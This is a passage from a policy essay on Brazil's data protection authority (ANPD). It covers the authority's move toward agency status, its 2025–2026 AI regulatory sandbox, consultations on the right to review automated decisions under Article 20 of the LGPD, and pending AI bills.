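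In 2022 the first council backed the provisional measure that gave the ANPD autonomy, and asked Congress to deal only with the institutional design and leave the LGPD's rights and duties unchanged. Data Privacy Brasil's *Prestação de Contas Mandato 2021-2023* (2023), an account of Bruno Bioni's term on the council, says that Bioni put the matter on the agenda and worked on the note of support with Natasha Nunes and Stefani Vogel. Steibel was an alternate at the time, but the account does not connect him with the note.

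### From autonomy to agency

Bolsonaro signed that measure on 13 June 2022, and it became Law 14.460 on 25 October. It turned the ANPD into a special kind of *autarquia*, which has its own legal personality, as Demarest's *Atuação da ANPD* (2024) explains. This was essentially the form Congress had chosen four years earlier. The authority's powers and internal organisation stayed the same. Araújo concludes in *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados como autarquia especial* that the change consolidated its technical, administrative and budgetary independence.

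That account is right about the authority's legal form but overstates its resources. *The Path Forward for the Brazilian National Data Protection Authority (ANPD)*, a policy brief published in October 2022 by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, draws on interviews in and around the authority. It found that officials were committed but had too little money and too few colleagues to regulate effectively. The Presidency was due to keep providing administrative support until the end of 2024, and cooperation with other regulators relied on personal contacts. Officials had to wait only six months after leaving before they could join companies they had supervised, under a general federal rule that the brief considered too blunt for this work.

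To address the shortage of money, the brief proposed a yearly charge on companies that process large amounts of data. It cited the European Union, which may charge the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision. A platform with a net income of 10 billion reais would pay at most 5 million. The charge would make the ANPD less dependent on the government's budget, but Congress would first have to undo the effect of the 2019 veto.

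In 2023 the government moved the ANPD, then attached to the Presidency, to the Ministry of Justice, where Congress had meant to put it in 2018. The council lost some independence as a result. The ministry now chairs it, and since 31 January 2024 the ministry, rather than the ANPD, has drawn up the shortlists for the non-government seats.

The latest change came in September 2025, when Lula used another provisional measure to turn the authority into the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados and create a specialist career with 200 posts. One complaint Parentoni recorded in 2019 was that the ANPD did not come under the law on regulatory agencies, which includes rules on how regulators work together. The ANPD now cites that law as the basis for its draft regulatory agenda for 2027–2028. The new career also addresses the old complaint that the authority had to borrow its staff from other parts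 of government, but only once the posts are filled.

In January 2026, the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Brazil, which lets companies send personal data there from the EU without extra safeguards. Before adopting such a decision, the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the country has an independent supervisory authority that functions effectively and has adequate enforcement powers. The Commission therefore found the ANPD acceptable, at least as part of the system as a whole. But Uruguay received the same recognition in 2012, when its regulator was a unit inside a government agency, so the Commission's approval is weak evidence that an authority is independent of the executive.

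## The authority and the oversight of AI, 2023 to 2026

The ANPD began working on AI while it was still understaffed for its existing duties. In 2023 it consulted the public on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited trial in which organisations test a technology and the regulator learns how the rules apply to it. The ANPD hoped the trial would supply evidence for future rules, make algorithms more transparent and encourage responsible innovation.

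ITS Rio replied jointly with UERJ Reg, the economic regulation laboratory at the law school of the State University of Rio de Janeiro. Their *Consulta Pública ANPD Sandbox Regulatório* is undated but mentions a Norwegian seminar of December 2023 as a future event. It bears both institutions' names, so its positions are ITS Rio's own, unlike those in the 2020 chapter by Souza, Perrone and Magrani. Perrone, who by then headed ITS Rio's law and technology area, was among its authors and reviewers.

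### What ITS Rio wanted from the sandbox

The ANPD asked 17 questions, and the answer about its legal competence shapes most of the others. ITS Rio and UERJ Reg argue that the ANPD may deal with an AI system only because the system processes personal data. They would let any kind of AI take part in the sandbox, including generative AI, but say it should concentrate on the effects on data protection. They therefore prefer the sandboxes of the Norwegian and British data protection authorities, which put data protection first, to Spain's, which focuses on AI itself.

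For example, a railway that used its cameras to follow individual passengers would process personal data, so the ANPD could admit it to the trial. The ANPD would have no authority over an AI system that predicted when rails would crack, because it would process no personal data, even though a mistake could kill people. The ANPD has good reason to stay within the powers the LGPD gives it, because companies could challenge anything it did beyond them. But on this argument, it cannot oversee AI as a whole under the LGPD.

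The two institutions thought the ANPD could make requests for review under Article 20 part of the trial, and check whether a company's way of handling them meets the law. They also listed the capacity to answer such requests among seven possible criteria for choosing projects. They did not design a test, but a lender could, for example, tell half of its refused applicants which factors its model uses, and tell the other half which factors counted against them. The ANPD could then compare how many people in each group found a mistake or got the decision changed, which would help settle how detailed an explanation has to be.

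ITS Rio and UERJ Reg held that the right amount of transparency depends on who receives the information and when. A refused customer needs different information from what the ANPD needs to inspect a model. They also held that every sandbox needs an open procedure but does not have to aim for transparent algorithms. The ANPD's trial, however, currently focuses on algorithmic transparency and compliance with the LGPD, according to the entry *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) in the OECD's policy database.

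The ANPD had also asked about a committee of experts from different sectors. ITS Rio and UERJ Reg wanted an open call for members. The committee would advise on the trial's design, the choice of projects and the monitoring, and the ANPD would take the decisions. Members could assess proposals blind, using criteria fixed in advance, and the ANPD would publish reports of their meetings. Blind assessment is a sensible precaution if some members come from companies that compete with the applicants, though in a small market members may recognise a project anyway.

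The ANPD had proposed a programme of 18 to 24 months. The reply would allow shorter trials, as well as trials of up to 36 months for complex technologies such as generative AI. It would also extend the training stage from a maximum of two months to six. Part of the reason is that the ANPD might have to negotiate with other regulators. A longer programme would also delay any rule that depends on its results.

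Some sandboxes excuse participants from certain rules. ITS Rio and UERJ Reg noted that Norway's instead gives companies guidance on what the law requires. If the ANPD wanted to lift some requirements, they advised it to choose those set by regulation rather than by statute, because an authority that suspends a statute may face legal obstacles. It could instead suspend its own penalties for the duration and within the limits of the trial. Applicants would have to list every legal requirement that might affect the trial, and could lose their place if the ANPD later found one they had left out.

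Suspending penalties is the safer course for the ANPD, which controls its own fines. But people harmed in the trial could still sue companies for damages, and companies would have one less incentive to be careful with people's data. The reply partly offsets this by asking applicants to describe the risks and how they would repair any harm. It also suggests that the ANPD could exclude children's data or limit some trials to services that businesses sell to other businesses.

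In their last answer, the two institutions asked the ANPD to set up formal procedures for consulting other regulators, because a trial of AI will raise questions within those regulators' competence. A trial of a bank's credit model, for example, would mean consulting the Central Bank. The request was apt, since such cooperation still depended on personal contacts. ITS Rio also published Alves's *Sandboxes Regulatórios de Inteligência Artificial*, a practical guide based on British experience that explains how to build an AI sandbox in phases, starting with its aims, audience and scope.

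### Three companies in the trial

The ANPD issued the call for participants on 27 June 2025, about a year and a half after the consultation, and published the final results on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence* (2025). Six companies passed, and the top three, Metatext, Synapse and IA Greenworld, got places. In ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025* (2025), Prevvine came fourth with 14.00 points, a tenth of a point behind IA Greenworld. By March 2026, Prevvine was taking part but IA Greenworld was not.

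The ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* describes the three products. Metatext makes a security platform that controls risks in AI agents and generative AI. Synapse's system uses real-time data to manage the flow of people in rail transport. Prevvine offers doctors a set of language models adapted to Brazilian medicine. A team from the University of São Paulo runs the tests with the ANPD in six cycles, each with a preparatory phase, a testing phase and an opinion for each company.

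The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and included no full tests. Prevvine connected its system to the university's evaluation software after three rounds of adjustments. In the next cycle, five health professionals from different parts of Brazil were each to give Prevvine's system 30 prompts. Synapse and the university set up a secure connection and a dedicated computer. Metatext had to narrow its project to the transparency of its tool and the anonymisation of the bank customers' data it receives.

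Some of this resembles what ITS Rio and UERJ Reg had recommended. The ANPD publishes interim reports, and one of its forms covers which other authorities have an interest in each product and how to coordinate with them. Another form has a heading on Article 20 and explainability. But from the ANPD's descriptions, none of the products obviously makes decisions about individuals as a lender's or an employer's software does. Prevvine's models affect patients only through a doctor, Synapse deals with crowds, and Metatext's tool protects other AI systems. The ANPD may therefore learn a good deal from the trial about anonymisation and documentation, but little about what happens when somebody asks for a review.

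The sandbox is supposed to inform the ANPD's rules. The federal Attorney General's Office treated the pilot as a stage in the impact analysis for the planned AI regulation (AGU, 2024). A board vote also cites the aim of collecting concrete evidence for that analysis (ANPD, 2025).

### What 124 contributors thought of Article 20

The ANPD also held a call for contributions specifically on AI and automated decisions, which opened on 6 November 2024 and, after an extension, closed on 24 January 2025. Its 15 questions covered the LGPD's principles, the legal grounds for using data, people's rights and good governance. The ANPD received 124 contributions, half of them from individuals, a quarter from companies, 22% from non-profit organisations and 3% from public institutions.

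The ANPD's technical note of April 2025 sorts the answers into agreements and disagreements. On Article 20 it does not name the contributors and rarely counts them, so readers cannot tell from it whether ITS Rio took part or how much support each position had. One contributor argued that a credit model has to process the data relevant to protecting credit, so the public interest in managing financial risk may override people's rights to object and to have data deleted. Another considered the right to object essential in credit analysis. Judging only by their arguments, the first may have been a lender and the second a consumer group.

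Contributors largely agreed that a decision should count as "solely automated" unless a person plays a meaningful part in it. An employee's mere endorsement of the software's result to get around the law would not be enough. The employee must be able to consider all the available input and output data. If the ANPD adopted this test, the bank in the earlier mortgage example could no longer avoid Article 20 by having a credit officer approve every refusal without reading it.

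Contributors disagreed about whether Article 20 should cover intermediate results. Two wanted it to cover those that influence a later decision, with the controller responsible for identifying them. Others replied that an intermediate result affects nobody, and one would exclude any decision that merely serves as an input to a wider assessment. The narrower view would leave a credit bureau's score outside Article 20 even when the lender follows it almost every time. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

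Some contributors wanted to limit reviews to high-risk decisions with legal or similar effects, and to exclude profiling for targeted advertising. The statute's wording contradicts them. Others claimed that the article doesn't cover generative AI, because a language model predicts the next word and doesn't make decisions. That describes the model correctly but ignores how people use it. If an employer lets a language model reject job applications that nobody reads, the applicants have been rejected through automated processing.

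The ANPD's summary is hard to follow on human review. It lists review by a qualified person among the points of agreement and the need for human review among the disagreements. The most likely explanation is that most contributors thought human review desirable in serious cases but disagreed on whether the law requires it. Opponents pointed out that lawmakers had deliberately removed it from the law, that it costs money, and that reviewers have prejudices of their own and tend to trust the machine. One contributor warned the ANPD against creating an expectation that has no basis in the LGPD. Supporters answered that people need human review to catch discrimination and errors.

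One suggestion that avoids the dispute over the veto is for the ANPD to treat a company's policy of human review as a mitigating circumstance when it inspects the company. This would give companies a reason to employ reviewers without requiring them to. It would not help customers of a company that chose to risk going without reviewers.

Contributors agreed more about explanations. They saw the main purpose of an explanation as letting people challenge a decision, so a company should explain the reasoning behind its criteria but need not set out the technical workings. This is close to Souza, Perrone and Magrani's position in 2020. Contributors disagreed about how much detail to give and what counts as a trade secret. Some proposed audits to verify claims of secrecy. Article 20 provides only for audits of discrimination, so the ANPD would probably have to use its general power to demand information.

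### No rule before 2029

By the middle of 2026, the ANPD had not issued a rule on Article 20. Machado and Vieira (2026), in *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026*, report that on 30 June staff were still drafting the measure on AI, which was to include guidance on the article. A separate regulation on the rights of data subjects was further along. The ANPD had published an impact analysis for it, but the board had not yet decided whether to open the draft to public consultation.

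ANPD's *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028*, a draft of its next two-year plan, lists the review of automated decisions as a separate item, the last of 17. It schedules an impact analysis for the first half of 2028 and a consultation for the second half, but sets no date for final approval, so a rule could not appear before 2029, more than eight years after the LGPD came into force. The regulation on data subjects' rights, which also covers Article 20, is due for approval in the first half of 2027. It is meant to standardise procedures and deadlines for answering requests, so it might at least set a deadline for companies to reply to refused customers.

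The late item would deal with the harder questions of fair procedure, what controllers must disclose, and criteria for a possible requirement of human intervention, so the ANPD has not ruled out human review. After the 2019 veto, its legal basis for making human review compulsory would be uncertain. A rule that set minimum standards for any review, such as considering the customer's arguments and new facts, would be easier to defend. In practice, companies might need a person to meet those standards.

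The ANPD has shown interest in the subject despite the delay. According to ANPD (2026), the agency took the item from the 2024 call for contributions. Its advisory council, the CNPD, this time asked for rules on automated decisions and the right to explanation. The agency also scanned 2,030 articles and news items from 31 sources and found AI in 67% of them. It says it accepted a proposal on preventing bias in automated systems, but none of the 17 items is devoted to it.

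A better explanation is the ANPD's other work. It took on new duties around the time it became an agency, a change Congress confirmed by law in February 2026. It now enforces a statute protecting children online and decrees of May 2026 on internet platforms and on digital violence against women. Nine of the 17 items in the draft come from these duties. CADE Project's *Brazil’s data protection authority sets enforcement priorities for 2026–2027* reports that AI is also among the ANPD's inspection priorities for those years, so the agency may take up cases about automated systems before it has finished the rules.

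Guidance on credit scoring, the topic ITS Rio started with, should come slightly sooner. The ANPD plans to approve guidance in the second half of 2028 on using personal data to protect credit. It would cover both the limits on data in risk analysis and the mass collection of data by data aggregators.

### Should the ANPD coordinate the oversight of AI?

Congress may give the ANPD a much larger role in regulating AI. Bill 2338 of 2023 would create a general law on artificial intelligence, and the Senate approved its version in December 2024. Under that version, the ANPD would coordinate a national system of AI regulation. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, such as the Central Bank in banking, and the ANPD would cover areas that have no regulator.

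The main argument for choosing the ANPD is that it already exists and handles many of the cases. The systems that refuse loans, screen job applicants and block drivers' accounts all use personal data. If a second authority supervised the same systems as AI, companies could face two sets of instructions and people would not know where to complain. The ANPD also has experience weighing trade secrets against people's rights. A new body would have to find staff and money from scratch, as the ANPD did.

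One contributor to the 2024 call argued against making the agency the coordinator, because most risks from AI do not involve personal data and require a very different kind of risk analysis. Specialists in consent and anonymisation have no particular skill in judging the cracked rail, for example, although under the Senate's design the transport regulator would do most of that work. A more practical objection is that the agency has had a legal duty to regulate Article 20, a single short article, since it opened, and its own draft agenda doesn't promise a rule by the end of 2028. A coordinator that slow could hold up every other regulator, unless Congress provides staff and money along with the new powers.

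Companies can also cite the bill as a reason for delay. Some contributors told the ANPD to wait for Congress before setting requirements for AI, and one denied that the agency had any power to regulate how organisations govern their AI systems. Others thought the ANPD could already issue guidelines on the personal data used to train and run these systems. The second position is stronger on Article 20, because the LGPD makes the ANPD responsible for that article whatever happens to the bill.

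ITS Rio and UERJ Reg's sandbox reply does not show whether the institute would favor the Senate's design or a separate AI authority. The reply claims that the ANPD's competence comes from personal data, but this concerns the current LGPD, and Congress can widen that competence by statute. The reply also requests formal cooperation between regulators, which would fit either option equally well.

In July 2026, Congress postponed the vote on the bill until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. The Senate's version gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, qualified by the context, the risk and the state of the technology. In June 2026, the science and technology committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved a second bill, on the rights of consumers who deal with AI, according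 to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). That bill would require transparency and audits against discrimination, and would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions. Either bill could restore by statute the right to human review that the 2019 veto removed, and would give it a firmer legal basis than an ANPD regulation.
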